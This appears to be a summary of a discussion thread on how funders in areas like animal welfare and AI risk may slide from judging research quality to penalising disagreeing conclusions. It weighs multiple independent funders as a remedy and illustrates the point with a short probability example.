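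A well-meaning funder can produce this result. Guy pointed out that it is hard to separate judgments of research quality from disagreement with the conclusions. He also worried that a funder might begin with a reasonable condition, asking only that researchers believe animals matter morally, and end up preferring those who share its opinion about how to help them. Similarly, an AI funder could begin by looking for people who take the risk seriously, and gradually come to treat a low estimate of it as a sign that someone doesn't.

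Rubi, the paper's most detailed critic in the thread, agreed that if people lost funding for criticising a field's dominant ideas, it would be a sign of terrible reasoning in that field. But Rubi didn't want funders to support weak work forever for fear that stopping would look like censorship. Rubi also admitted that it is hard for funders to tell a wrong criticism from one that merely contradicts what they believe. A skeptic with good arguments therefore has to convince someone who is likely to find them poor.

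The most commonly suggested remedy was more funders. One commenter thought this would help, partly because repeated rejection by funders who decide independently would be better evidence that the work was weak. The same commenter warned that extra funders would add little if they agreed about everything, and that if they agreed about nothing, some would fund work that others considered harmful. Another commenter replied that even like-minded funders would be much less likely to all reject someone for having upset a particular person.

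How much having several funders helps depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose each of three funders has a 50% chance of rejecting a good skeptical proposal because of its conclusion. The chance that all three reject it is 12.5% if they decide independently, but 50% if two of them follow the third.
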